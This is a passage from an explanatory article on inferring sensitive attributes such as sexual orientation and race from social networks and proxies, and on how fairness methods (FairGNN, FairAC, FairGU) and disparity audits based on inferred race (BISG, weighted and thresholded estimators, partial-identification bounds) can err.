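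In the best-known early result, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles for a class project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and predicted men's sexual orientation from the share of their friends who identified as gay men. Gay men had around seven times as many gay friends as straight men, according to FlowingData, which quotes the project's abstract. The students then ran the program on men who had not stated their orientation. They already knew that ten of these men were gay, and the program identified all ten, DaniWeb reported, citing the *Boston Globe*. The program did less well for lesbians and bisexual people, according to The Escapist.

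Ten correct answers about gay men don't show how many straight men the program would mislabel. The sample contained 1,544 straight men, 21 bisexual men and 33 gay men. If the program found all 33 gay men but also flagged 5% of the straight men (a hypothetical rate), it would mislabel 77 straight men, more than twice the number of gay men.

The published accuracy may not apply to people who choose to withhold an attribute. Zheleva and Getoor chose at random which profiles to hide, and Mislove and colleagues chose at random which students to treat as known. Real users decide for themselves what to withhold, and those who withhold an attribute may have unusual friends, or friends who also withhold it. Jernigan and Mistree did test ten men who had withheld theirs, but they could check the answers only because they knew the men.

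Social connections can also reveal attributes of people without an account. Many apps offer to import a new user's contact list, which can include people who never joined, as Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* explains. Science News Explores' *Social networks can learn about you through your friends* describes research by a scientist named Garcia in which friends' data accurately predicted whether people were married, where they lived and what their political opinions were. The result for political opinions conflicts with the failure on the college students, so prediction accuracy seems to depend on the network as well as the attribute.

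### How a graph neural network uses the links

Newer methods use a graph neural network, a model that predicts something about a person from their own features and those of the people they are connected to. Each user starts with a vector of numbers that describes their profile. Each layer of the network then performs two steps for every user *v*:

*a* = AGGREGATE(the current vectors of *v*'s neighbours)

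new vector of *v* = COMBINE(the current vector of *v*, *a*)

The first step might be an average, and training sets the weights for mixing the vectors. After one layer, Nina's vector contains information about her friends. After two, it also contains information about their friends, because the first layer already added that information to her friends' vectors. A final layer turns her vector into a prediction.

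A graph neural network mixes each person's data with data from their connections. If most links join people of the same group, this mixing makes members of a group look more alike to the model, whatever it is meant to predict. Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, measured the effect on Pokec, a Slovak social network. The models predicted users' field of work, and the sensitive attribute was which of two regions they lived in. About 95% of the friendships were within a region. A neural network that ignored friendships was right for 65.3% of users, and its rate of positive predictions differed by 3.8 percentage points between the regions. A standard graph neural network was right for 70.2%, but the difference grew to 9.9 points.

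### FairGNN, step by step

FairGNN is Dai and Wang's method for shrinking that gap when few users have disclosed the attribute. In their larger Pokec sample, they gave it the region of only 200 of the 67,797 users.

It first trains an estimator, a graph neural network, on those 200 users. The estimator gives everyone else a probability *ŝ* of living in the first region, while the 200 keep their true values. Given one random user from each region, the estimator assigns the higher probability to the one from the first region about 80% of the time, compared with 69% for an estimator that ignored friendships.

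A separate graph neural network, the classifier, learns from 500 users whose field of work is known. It produces a vector *h* and a predicted field *ŷ* for each user.

The third model is the adversary, which predicts *ŝ* from *h*. Training makes the adversary as accurate as possible while changing the classifier so that the adversary does worse. If a good adversary cannot recover the region from *h*, then *ŷ*, which the classifier computes from *h*, should not depend on the region.

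This kind of training is unstable, so Dai and Wang add a penalty on the covariance between the estimated attribute and the prediction:

*L*_R = |Cov(*ŝ*, *ŷ*)| = |E[(*ŝ* − E[*ŝ*])(*ŷ* − E[*ŷ*])]|

The penalty is zero when the predictions show no overall tendency to rise or fall with *ŝ*. The full objective is

min (classifier, estimator) max (adversary) *L*_C + *L*_E + α*L*_R − β*L*_A

where *L*_C, *L*_E and *L*_A are the prediction errors of the classifier, the estimator and the adversary, and α and β set how much weight fairness gets. The adversary maximises the expression by reducing its own error, and the classifier minimises it partly by increasing that error. (The paper defines *L*_A with the opposite sign, which would reward the adversary for failing. Reading it as an error makes the formula consistent.)

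The table shows results for one common type of graph neural network. Each cell gives the ordinary model's figure, then FairGNN's. The gaps are in percentage points, measured with users' true attributes.

| Dataset | Attribute known for | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 200 of 67,797 | 70.2% → 70.0% | 9.9 → 0.9 | 9.1 → 1.7 |
| Pokec-n | 200 of 66,569 | 70.5% → 70.1% | 9.6 → 0.8 | 12.8 → 1.1 |
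| NBA | 50 of 403 | 71.2% → 71.1% | 7.9 → 1.0 | 17.8 → 1.2 |

The NBA data links basketball players through Twitter. The task is to predict whether a player earns more than the median, and the sensitive attribute is whether he is from the United States.

FairGNN nearly closed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the estimator, using only the 200 users whose attribute was known left a much larger gap. The estimator did not have to be very good, since a version that ignored friendships left only a slightly larger final gap.

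Dai and Wang also offer a proof that a rough estimator is enough to achieve demographic parity. Suppose that 80% of the users the estimator places in group A belong there, and that 30% of those it places in group B are really in A. If the adversary cannot tell the two inferred groups apart, their vectors have the same distribution, even though the groups contain different shares of users from A. That is possible only if the vectors of the true groups also have the same distribution, which gives demographic parity.

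The proof assumes that, among people who truly belong to the same group, the estimator's mistakes are unrelated to the vector *h*. Dai and Wang justify this by noting that the estimator and the classifier share no parameters. But both models use the same profiles and friendships, so someone in group A whose friends are mostly in group B may get both a wrong label and an unusual *h*.

Mislabelling can hide a gap in approval rates, as an invented example shows. Groups A and B each have 100 people, and the estimator wrongly places 20 members of A in B. A model approves 40 of the 80 people labelled A and 60 of the 120 labelled B, so both rates appear to be 50%. If none of the 20 mislabelled people was approved, the true rates are 40% for A and 60% for B.

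The measured gaps suggest that nothing this bad happened on Pokec. But region is easy to infer from friendships, and evidence from Facebook suggests that sex is harder. Dai and Wang also picked the 200 users at random, and they set aside a quarter of the users with complete records for validation, which a platform with only 200 answers could not do.

### Noisy answers, empty profiles and deleted users

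FairGNN treats the disclosed attributes as true. Dai and Wang pointed out that some users enter false ones to protect their privacy. Their 2023 paper, *Learning Fair Graph Neural Networks with Limited and Private Sensitive Attribute Information*, extends FairGNN to noisy, privacy-protected attributes.

An estimator can learn from noisy answers because noise that hides one person's answer averages out over many. Suppose each user reports the true group with probability 0.75 and the wrong one otherwise. Nina's report would then move even odds on her group only to 3 to 1. But if 80% of a large set of users are in A, about 65% will report A (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), and anyone who knows the noise rate can calculate the 80% from the 65%. The noise protects only people who answered, and the estimator still guesses the attribute of those who didn't.

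Some users leave the whole profile blank, often because they have just joined. *Fair Attribute Completion on Graph with Missing Attributes* (Guo, Chu and Li, 2023) introduces FairAC, which fills the gap with information from friends. It first compresses each complete profile into a vector, using an adversary to remove information about the sensitive attribute. It then blanks some of the complete profiles and learns to rebuild their vectors as weighted averages of their friends' vectors. The weights depend on each person's position in the network, and training adjusts them so that the rebuilt vector also reveals as little as possible about the sensitive attribute.

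FairAC therefore never has to assign a person with a blank profile to a group. But it requires the true attribute of everyone whose profile is complete, which is far more than 200 people.

FairAC's advantage over FairGNN is hard to judge. Guo and colleagues tested both on Pokec-z and added the gap in positive predictions to the gap in true-positive rates. For FairGNN, they filled each blank profile with the average of the friends' profiles. With 80% of profiles blank, the total was 0.7 points for FairAC and 1.0 for FairGNN. With 10% blank, FairGNN had the slightly smaller total (0.46 against 0.51) and was also more accurate (69.4% against 66.3%). FairAC's largest lead, with 30% blank, is doubtful because the paper gives FairGNN the same two gaps on Pokec-z as on the NBA data, 0.95 and 1.63, which looks like a copying error.

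Other users ask a platform to delete their data. Retraining a model from scratch after every request takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that try to remove a person's influence from a trained model. In *FairGU*, Luo, Qing and colleagues (2026) found that these methods often make a model less fair. Their method trains a model with FairGNN's estimator, adversary and covariance penalty, then adds a deletion step.

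That step measures how strongly each model parameter affects the error on the deleted users and on the training data as a whole. FairGU then shrinks the parameters that are unusually important for the deleted users. In the simplest setting, a parameter with an importance of 8 for those users and 2 overall shrinks to a quarter of its size.

Luo and colleagues tested this by deleting 5% of users. On Pokec-z, the gap in positive predictions was 1.1 points with FairGU and 6.0 points with FairGNN combined with an existing unlearning method. FairGU was also more accurate (67.6% against 64.6%). On Income, a dataset where the attribute is race, FairGU's gap was 0.4 points. Links in that dataset represent similar characteristics, not friendships, so the result is weak evidence about inferring race from a social network.

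The estimator's quality mattered more here than in Dai and Wang's tests. When Luo and colleagues trained the estimator alongside the other parts instead of beforehand, the gap on Income rose from 0.4 to 4.2 points.

### Is it private to guess everyone's attribute?

Luo and colleagues say FairGU infers missing attributes "privately", yet they criticise earlier fair methods because estimating a missing attribute "reconstructs information that users may not have wanted to reveal". FairGU's estimator also reconstructs such information, using the same training formula as FairGNN's.

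Their only privacy test is a membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a given person's data was used to train the model. A score of 50% means the attacker is only guessing, and FairGU scored between 50.2% and 51.2%. The four unlearning methods they compared it with also did well, scoring between 50.6% and 53.1%. More importantly, the test does not measure how well someone could find out which group Nina belongs to.

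Fair training offers some protection against outsiders who see only the classifier's vectors or predictions. If the adversary fails, these outsiders should learn less about users' attributes than they would from an ordinary model. But FairGNN and FairGU both use a linear adversary, the simplest kind, and a more powerful one might recover what it misses.

To train FairGNN, the platform itself must compute a probability for every user who withheld the attribute. The published algorithm returns the trained estimator along with the classifier, so the platform can repeat the guesses at any time. Deleting the probabilities and the estimator after training would reduce the risk, but neither method includes that step.

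Guesses that are inaccurate on average can still expose the people whose attribute is easy to guess, and Zheleva and Getoor's Flickr results show how an attacker can concentrate on them. Wrong guesses can also hurt people, for instance if an employer comes to believe that a straight man is gay.

A better defence of the estimator is that it reveals nothing the platform could not already work out from the friendships and disclosed attributes it holds. That is true, but having a file that lists users' religions is still different from being able to produce one. Whether it is acceptable for people to be exposed by what their friends disclose is a moral question as well as a technical one.

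Researchers could test whether the trained models help an attacker infer withheld attributes. They would give one attacker the models, friendships and public profiles, and check whether that attacker guesses better than one who has only the friendships and profiles. The papers that introduced FairGNN, FairAC and FairGU do not report such a test.

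## How far off is a disparity measured with inferred attributes?

An audit based on inferred attributes can show a gap that is much too large, much too small or in the wrong direction. The predictor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to which of these will happen, because that depends on which people the predictor mislabels. If Black applicants in prosperous areas tend to get both a loan and the wrong label, many successful applicants are left out of the Black approval rate, and the gap looks too wide. Mistakes unrelated to the decision make the gap look too small, because they mix the groups together.

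### Two ways to calculate the gap

The auditor starts with the decision on each applicant *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), and the probability *p*ᵢ(*u*) that the applicant belongs to group *u*, from a method such as BISG.

The thresholded estimator turns the probabilities into labels. The auditor picks a cut-off *q* of at least 0.5 and puts an applicant in group *u* if *p*ᵢ(*u*) is above it. Anyone who passes the cut-off for no group drops out of the audit. If *N*ᵤ people pass it for group *u*, that group's approval rate is

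rate(*u*) = Σ *ŷ*ᵢ / *N*ᵤ, summing over those *N*ᵤ people

The weighted estimator, which Chen and colleagues proposed as an alternative, keeps everyone and counts each person fractionally in every group:

rate(*u*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(*u*) *ŷ*ᵢ / Σ *p*ᵢ(*u*), summing over all applicants

Someone with a 70% probability of being in group *a* counts as 0.7 of a person in group *a* and 0.3 of a person in group *b*. With either estimator, the disparity is rate(*a*) − rate(*b*).

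These formulas measure violations of demographic parity. An auditor can also use them for equalized odds by applying them separately to people who would repay and people who would not. This is a stronger requirement, because the probabilities must then be right within each set, but BISG's probabilities describe everyone with a given surname and address, whether or not they would repay.

### Two lenders in one town

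Two lending examples from Chen and colleagues show how much the estimators can differ. Both use the same town as before, where group *a* makes up 70 of the 100 people in the high-income neighbourhood and 30 of the 100 in the low-income one. The auditor knows only where people live, and so assigns everyone in the high-income neighbourhood a 0.7 probability of being in group *a* and everyone in the other a 0.3 probability.

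The first lender is the one that approves everyone with a high income and nobody else, which produces a true gap of 40 points.

With a cut-off of 0.5, thresholding puts the whole high-income neighbourhood in group *a* and the whole low-income neighbourhood in group *b*. The measured rates are 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

Weighting gives the right answer. The neighbourhoods have 100 and 0 approvals, and the weights for each group add up to 100:

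rate(*a*) = (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0) / 100 = 70%

rate(*b*) = (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0) / 100 = 30%

The second lender also prefers people with high incomes, but within each neighbourhood it approves group *b* more often than group *a*.

| | High-income neighbourhood | Low-income neighbourhood | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group *a* | 49 of 70 (70%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 55 of 100 |
| Group *b* | 24 of 30 (80%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 45 of 100 |
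| Everyone | 73 of 100 | 27 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The true gap is 10 points. Thresholding compares the two neighbourhoods and gives 73% − 27% = 46 points. Weighting gives

rate(*a*) = (0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27) / 100 = 59.2%

rate(*b*) = (0.3 × 73 + 0.7 × 27) / 100 = 40.8%

and a gap of 18.4 points. This time weighting is wrong too, because it gives everyone in a neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average approval rate. In the high-income neighbourhood that average is 73%, although the lender approved 70% of group *a* and 80% of group *b*. Some of group *b*'s approvals therefore count towards group *a*.

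### Where the errors come from

Chen and colleagues proved that, in a large sample, the weighted estimator misses a group's true rate by

error in rate(*u*) = −E[Cov(1[*A* = *u*], *Ŷ* | *Z*)] / P(*A* = *u*)

Here *Z* stands for the proxies, and 1[*A* = *u*] equals 1 for members of group *u* and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive if members of the group get approved more often than other people with the same proxies, and negative if they get approved less often.

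With two groups, the covariance in a neighbourhood is the share of one group times the share of the other times the difference in their approval rates. For the second lender and group *a*, it is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.80) = −0.021 in the high-income neighbourhood, and it is the same in the low-income neighbourhood. Dividing by group *a*'s share of the population, 0.5, gives −0.042, so weighting overstates group *a*'s approval rate by 4.2 points. It understates group *b*'s rate by the same amount, and the two errors add up to the 8.4 points. The first lender approves both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood, so its covariance is zero.

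If a loan officer favours white applicants over Black applicants with the same surnames and addresses, the weighted estimator will therefore understate the gap, and this is the kind of discrimination an audit most needs to catch. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) gives the matching condition for BISG, whose standard estimates are biased unless the outcome is independent of race among people with the same surname, location and other recorded characteristics.

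An automated model can meet that condition in principle, because its decisions depend only on its inputs. If the attribute predictor uses all of the same inputs, people with the same proxies always get the same decision. BISG, however, uses only surname and address. If white applicants have higher incomes than Black applicants with the same surnames and addresses, the decisions of a model that favors higher incomes will still covary with race within those groups.

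The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are accurate for the people in the audit. Census figures describe all residents, and those who apply for a loan may have a different racial mix, which would add another error.

The thresholded estimator's error has two parts. Chen and colleagues give a longer formula, which for two groups simplifies to

error in rate(*u*) = *w* × (*r*_w − *r*_c) − *m* × (*r*_m − *r*_c)

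- *w* is the share of people labelled *u* who belong to the other group, and *r*_w is their approval rate.
- *m* is the share of group *u* who did not get the label, and *r*_m is their approval rate.
- *r*_c is the approval rate of the members of *u* whom the predictor labelled correctly.

At the second lender, 30% of the people labelled *a* belong to *b*, and the lender approves them 10 points more often than the correctly labelled members of *a*, which adds 3 points to group *a*'s measured approval rate. Another 30% of group *a* live in the low-income neighbourhood and get the wrong label. The lender approves them 50 points less often than the correctly labelled members, so leaving them out adds 15 points. Together, the two errors raise group *a*'s approval rate from a true 55% to a measured 73%. The same errors in reverse lower group *b*'s rate from 45% to 27%.

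Unequal treatment of neighbours accounts for 6 of the 36 points of total error, and differences between neighbourhoods account for the other 30. Any lender that approves more people in rich areas will produce the second kind of error if race and wealth have the same geographic pattern.

### Seventeen million mortgage applications

Chen and colleagues then tested both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record the applicant's race. The public data contain no names, so the only proxy was the racial mix of adults in the applicant's census tract.

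Thresholding overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. It got the white approval rate about right but underestimated the Black and Hispanic rates. The Black applicants it identified lived in mostly Black tracts, and lenders approved them less often than Black applicants elsewhere.

The size of the error depended heavily on the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%. At 0.9, an applicant counts as Black only if more than 90% of the adults in their tract are Black, and few Black Americans live in such tracts.

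Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that 0.5 is the best cut-off. The error was smaller at 0.5 because two errors partly cancelled. Differences between tracts widened the measured gap, while higher approval rates for white applicants than for their Black neighbours narrowed it. The balance could be different in other data, and an auditor who lacks the true attribute cannot check it.

Weighting understated the same gaps. The theorem predicts this because most people in the data lived in tracts where white applicants were approved at a higher rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

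The pattern was different for Asian applicants. Thresholding could overstate or understate their gap with white applicants, and weighting understated it only slightly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Asian Americans living in more racially mixed areas and having incomes closer to those of white Americans.

The same reasoning suggests the results may not carry over to sex. Men and women mostly live in the same neighbourhoods, so a predictor based on first names should avoid most of the error that comes from differences in wealth between areas. For religion or caste in a segregated city, the error could be as large as it is for race in the United States.

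Earlier mortgage studies used full BISG, with surnames as well as addresses. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, summarise three of them. Baines and Courchane (2014), writing for a lenders' trade association, and Zhang (2018) both found that BISG overstated racial gaps. Voicu (2018) found that it could also understate them, depending on how the analyst used the probabilities. Critics of the CFPB's 2013 case against the car lender Ally used the overestimates to support their arguments.

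*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) found that the census tables behind BISG generally add negligible uncertainty to a measured gap. The main problem is probably bias, which a larger sample does not remove. A narrow confidence interval around a BISG estimate is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is close to the true gap.

### When mistakes are unrelated to the decision

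In the simplest case, the mislabelled members of a group have the same average outcome as the correctly labelled ones. The measured gap is then always smaller than the true one, by an amount the auditor can calculate.

Let *r*_a and *r*_b be the true approval rates of two groups. Call the share of people labelled *a* who really belong to *a* the purity of that predicted group, *π*_a, and define *π*_b in the same way. Each predicted group is a mixture of the two true groups, so the measured rates are

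measured rate(*a*) = *π*_a *r*_a + (1 − *π*_a) *r*_b

measured rate(*b*) = *π*_b *r*_b + (1 − *π*_b) *r*_a

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (*π*_a + *π*_b − 1) × true gap

If both purities are 97%, the measured gap is 94% of the true one. If they add up to 1, the labels carry no information and the measured gap is zero. If they add up to less than 1, the measured gap has the opposite sign from the true one.

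High accuracy does not guarantee high purity, especially for a small group. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants belong to group *b* and the rest to group *a*, and the predictor labels 90% of each group correctly. It labels 9 members of *b* and 9 members of *a* as *b*, so the purity of predicted group *b* is only 50%. The purity of predicted group *a* is 81/82, or 98.8%. The measured gap would then be just under half the true gap.

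In this situation thresholding can do better than weighting. If a third lender in the same town approves 80% of group *a* and 40% of group *b* in both neighbourhoods, the true gap is 40 points. The lender approves 68 people in the high-income neighbourhood and 52 in the other, so thresholding gives 16 points, which matches the rule (40 × (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) = 16). Weighting gives 63.2% − 56.8% = 6.4 points and so misses 84% of the gap, even though this lender discriminates more directly than the other two.

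The auditor can rely on the rule only if the predictor's mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, which is often not the case when the predictor uses addresses.

### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues separated the effect of mixing from that of mistakes related to the outcome. They matched car-insurance premiums to 1,851,858 North Carolina voters in 100 ZIP codes who had reported their race, and gave each voter the most likely label according to BIFSG.

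Of the voters labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, a measure of purity that the paper calls accuracy. Only 64.7% of Black voters were labelled Black, and 32.3% were labelled white.

To isolate the effect of mixing, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's self-reported group, then compared the inferred groups. This removes any link between inference mistakes and premiums within a self-reported group. They then repeated the comparison with the original premiums. The table shows the premium gap between each group and white voters, in dollars a month.

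| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

The middle column follows from the paper's confusion matrix, which shows how many people from each true group got each label. If each person's premium is replaced with the average for their true group, the people labelled Black pay only $2.08 more than white voters, because about a fifth of them are white. The people labelled white pay $0.37 more than white voters, because they include 140,072 Black voters. The difference between the two labelled groups is therefore $1.71. The two-group rule gives a similar answer, $1.59, although it ignores Hispanic, Asian and other voters.

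Mixing alone would therefore reduce the measured Black–white gap by more than a third. But with the original premiums, using inferred race overstated the gap by 29%.

Much of this reversal comes from how the researchers obtained the premiums. They used average quotes from a website for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, as they did not have the prices voters actually paid. The quotes varied only by ZIP code, age and sex, so two neighbours of the same age and sex had the same premium whatever their race.

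BIFSG also uses the ZIP code, so its mistakes are related to the premiums. It tends to label white people in mostly Black areas as Black, and Black people in mostly white areas as white. The inferred groups are therefore more segregated than the real ones. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond its proportional share, BIFSG labelled about 122 more people as Black. (The paper defines this counting error with the opposite sign, but its reported averages fit only this reading.) Premiums were higher in the ZIP codes with more Black voters, so exaggerating the segregation also exaggerated the price gap. The first lender in the town produced the same kind of error.

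Adjusting for other characteristics did not remove the overstatement. With controls for age and sex, the Black–white gap was $2.55 using self-reported race and $3.26 using inferred race. Adding controls for each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced these gaps to $1.74 and $2.27, so inferred race still overstated the gap by 31%. For Hispanic voters, inferred race understated the gap without controls and slightly overstated it with them.

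An insurer's own prices also depend on driving records and credit, which differ between neighbours. BIFSG's mistakes may therefore be less closely linked to those prices, and the overstatement may shrink or become an understatement. The study shows that a predictor can overstate a gap overall even though mixing groups reduces the measured gap, but an insurer can't infer from this which way its own audit will err.

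### Small-business loans

Predicting individuals' race more accurately can make the measurement of a racial gap less accurate. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) found this in *Imputing Race* when they compared several predictors on 267,212 loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, a US government scheme that supported small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. The borrowers in the sample had reported their race. The outcome was whether the loan came from a fintech (technology-based) lender rather than a conventional bank.

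| Self-reported race | Loans | Share from fintech lenders |
|---|---|---|
| White | 150,681 | 8.8% |
| Black | 63,242 | 37.5% |
| Hispanic | 23,907 | 26.5% |
| Asian | 22,627 | 30.2% |

Each predictor assigned every borrower to the most likely group. BIFSG overstated the Hispanic–white gap by more than 40%, while NamePrism, a classifier designed to recognise nationalities from names, understated it by about 30%.

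Some gaps changed direction. BIFSG put the Hispanic share above the Black share, although the true Black share was 11 points higher. BISG, BIFSG and a machine-learning tool called Zest Race Predictor all reversed the smaller gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Every reversal the paper describes was between two minority groups. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez contrast their results with a 2022 study of ride-hailing by Rieke and colleagues, in which inferred race reliably gave the right direction for gaps.

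BIFSG had the best overall score for classifying individuals, yet it gave the worst estimates of the Black–Hispanic and Hispanic–white gaps. NamePrism was worst at identifying Black and white borrowers but came closest to the true Black–Hispanic gap. An auditor who picks the predictor that classifies individuals best may therefore get a poor estimate of the disparity. The files contained business addresses instead of home addresses, which could have made the methods that use location less accurate.

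In another set of small-business loans, BISG understated the gap. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied about 12,000 applicants to Lendio, an online loan marketplace. They had no self-reported race, so they found applicants' LinkedIn photographs and classified each person as Black or non-Black with software and manual checks. In a separate sample with self-reported race, the photo-based labels had a correlation of 0.87 with the self-reports.

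When race was identified from photographs, lenders approved 6.2% of applications from Black applicants and 8.5% of the others, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. With race inferred by BISG instead, the rates were 7.0% and 8.3%. That gap of 1.3 points understates the photograph-based gap by 43%.

The approval rates for each kind of mistake show why:

| Photo-based label | BISG label | Approval rate |
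|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 5.6% |
| Black | Non-Black | 6.7% |
| Non-Black | Black | 8.7% |
| Non-Black | Non-Black | 8.5% |

The non-Black applicants whom BISG labelled Black had an approval rate 3.1 points higher than the correctly labelled Black applicants, so including them raised the measured Black approval rate. The Black applicants whom BISG missed also had a higher rate than the correctly labelled ones, but only by 1.1 points, so leaving them out lowered the measured rate by less.

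This result is more consistent with the mortgage test than it looks. Greenwald and colleagues assigned labels at random according to the BISG probabilities, so a person with a 30% probability of being Black had a 30% chance of being labeled Black. On average, this gives the same rates as the weighted estimator, which also understated the mortgage gaps.

In data on Paycheck Protection Program borrowers, BISG was also more likely to miss Black business owners who had postgraduate degrees or worked in richer areas. Because lenders serve different customers, BISG can understate disparities more for some lenders than for others. Greenwald and colleagues found a larger understatement for traditional lenders than for fintech firms.

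They suggest that some lenders may be responding to the regulator's method. A lender that knows examiners use BISG can narrow its measured gap by approving more non-Black applicants whose names and addresses suggest that they are Black. The approval rates are consistent with this, but ordinary mislabelling could produce the same pattern.

### Health records

In medicine, an auditor often knows the race of some patients and must infer it for the rest. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied this situation using American primary care practices' records of 1.8 million patients from the first quarter of 2018. Just after the quarter ended, 41% of them had no recorded race, but the practices supplied it later, so the researchers could compare an early audit with one based on nearly complete data.

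The early audit left out patients without a recorded race, who tended to be older and less healthy. As a result, it understated how often most groups had the conditions and tests in the study. For a common diabetes blood test, the rates were 3.6 to 5.6 percentage points too low, depending on the group. Because the rates were too low for every group, the errors partly cancelled when the researchers compared groups, and the average error in the gaps was only 1.3 points.

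Gosciak and colleagues then used BIFSG probabilities as weights. This reduced the average error in the groups' rates for all six health outcomes, but it significantly reduced the error in the gaps between groups for only three: diabetes diagnoses, electrocardiograms and the diabetes blood test. The weighted rates were often too high for minority groups but never for white patients.

The estimated gap between two groups can become less accurate even when the estimated rate for each group improves. Suppose leaving patients out makes both the white rate and the Black rate 5 points too low. The gap between them is still correct. If weighting then leaves the white rate 1 point too low and the Black rate 2 points too high, both rates are more accurate, but the gap is off by 3 points.

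## Can the error be corrected or bounded?

An auditor with only inferred attributes can usually calculate a range that must contain the true gap, but the range is often too wide to be useful. To narrow it, the auditor needs either an assumption about how the decisions relate to the attribute or a sample of people who have stated their own attribute.

### What two datasets leave open

In the lending examples, the auditor has two datasets. One links addresses to loan decisions, and the other, the census, links addresses to group membership. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved that two such datasets are generally not enough to determine the gap, however many people they cover, unless the proxies perfectly predict either the attribute or the decision.

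The lender that prefers high incomes but favours group *b* within each neighbourhood approved 73 people in the high-income neighbourhood, which has 70 members of group *a* and 30 of group *b*. Even if it approved all 30 members of *b*, the other 43 approvals went to *a*. Group *a* therefore received between 43 and 70 approvals there, since it has only 70 members. In the low-income neighbourhood, which has 30 members of *a* and 70 of *b*, the lender approved 27 people, and anywhere from 0 to 27 of them could belong to *a*.

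In total, the lender approved between 43 and 97 of group *a*'s 100 members. It approved 100 people across both groups, so group *b* received between 3 and 57 approvals. The gap therefore lies between −14 points (43% − 57%) and 94 points (97% − 3%), a range that includes the true gap of 10 points.

In general, if a share *q* of a neighbourhood belongs to group *a* and the lender approves a share *r* of the residents, the share who are both in group *a* and approved lies between

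max(0, *q* + *r* − 1) and min(*q*, *r*)

The auditor calculates these limits for every value of the proxies and adds them up. Every gap within the resulting bounds is consistent with both datasets, so a better formula or a larger sample can't narrow the bounds. Kallus and colleagues derive similar bounds for gaps in true-positive and true-negative rates.

The lender that approves all high-income applicants and no others is an example of the exception. Address predicts its decisions perfectly, so the lower and upper limits on the gap are both 40 points. The limits would also be equal for an automated model if the proxies included all of its inputs, but the auditor would need a second dataset that links those inputs to race, and the census does not contain credit histories.

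Kallus and colleagues calculated the bounds for a random sample of 14,903 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using county, income or both as proxies. The bounds always contained the true gap but were too wide to rule out a gap of zero. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race well enough to make the bounds narrow.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

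An auditor can narrow the range by ruling out some possibilities. The table shows how different assumptions change the bounds for the lender above, whose true gap is 10 points.

| Assumption about applicants in the same neighbourhood | Range for the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −14 to 94 |
| Group *a* never has a higher approval rate than group *b* | −14 to 18.4 |
| Group *a* never has a lower approval rate than group *b* | 18.4 to 94 |
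| The two rates differ by at most 10 points | 10 to 26.8 |
| The two rates are equal | 18.4 |

The last assumption turns the range into a single number, the weighted estimate, which is wrong for this lender.

The third row is also wrong, although an auditor looking for discrimination against group *b* might find its assumption natural. The auditor couldn't detect the mistake from either dataset, because neither links group membership to decisions. The auditor has to defend the assumption with knowledge of how the lender works.

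Kallus and colleagues also tried a milder assumption on the mortgage data. They assumed that the racial mix among applicants with the same decision changes only gradually with income. This narrowed the ranges only slightly.

### How a small self-reported sample helps

A company may be able to learn some customers' attributes from a survey, or by matching its records to a public file such as a voter register. If these customers are a random sample, the auditor can compare approval rates among them directly, but the result may be imprecise. With 200 people from each group and approval rates of 55% and 45%, the margin of error is about 10 points, as large as the gap.

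In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) use such a sample in a less demanding way. They calculate two estimates of the gap from everyone's inferred attributes, then use the sample to check whether the true gap lies between them.

One is the weighted estimate, and the other is the linear estimate, which comes from fitting a straight line to the outcomes plotted against the predicted probabilities. The slope is the predicted difference in outcome between someone with a probability of 1 and someone with a probability of 0.

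Let *A* be 1 for members of group *a* and 0 for everyone else, and let *p* be the predicted probability of belonging to *a*. If the probabilities are well calibrated and the dataset is large, then

weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(*Ŷ*, *A* | *p*)] / Var(*A*)

linear estimate = true gap + E[Cov(*Ŷ*, *p* | *A*)] / Var(*p*)

The covariance in the weighted formula is positive if, among people with the same predicted probability, members of group *a* get the outcome more often. The covariance in the linear formula is positive if, among people who truly belong to the same group, those with a higher predicted probability get the outcome more often. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the linear estimate too high, so the true gap lies between them. When both are negative, the weighted estimate is too high and the linear estimate too low, so the true gap still lies between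 them. When the signs differ, the estimates are both too low or both too high, and the true gap can lie outside the range between them.

The lending town illustrates each case. The last row shows a new lender that approves 80% of group *a* and 70% of group *b* in the high-income neighbourhood, and 40% of group *a* and 30% of group *b* in the low-income one.

| Lender's policy | Weighted | True gap | Linear |
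|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only income | 40 | 40 | 250 |
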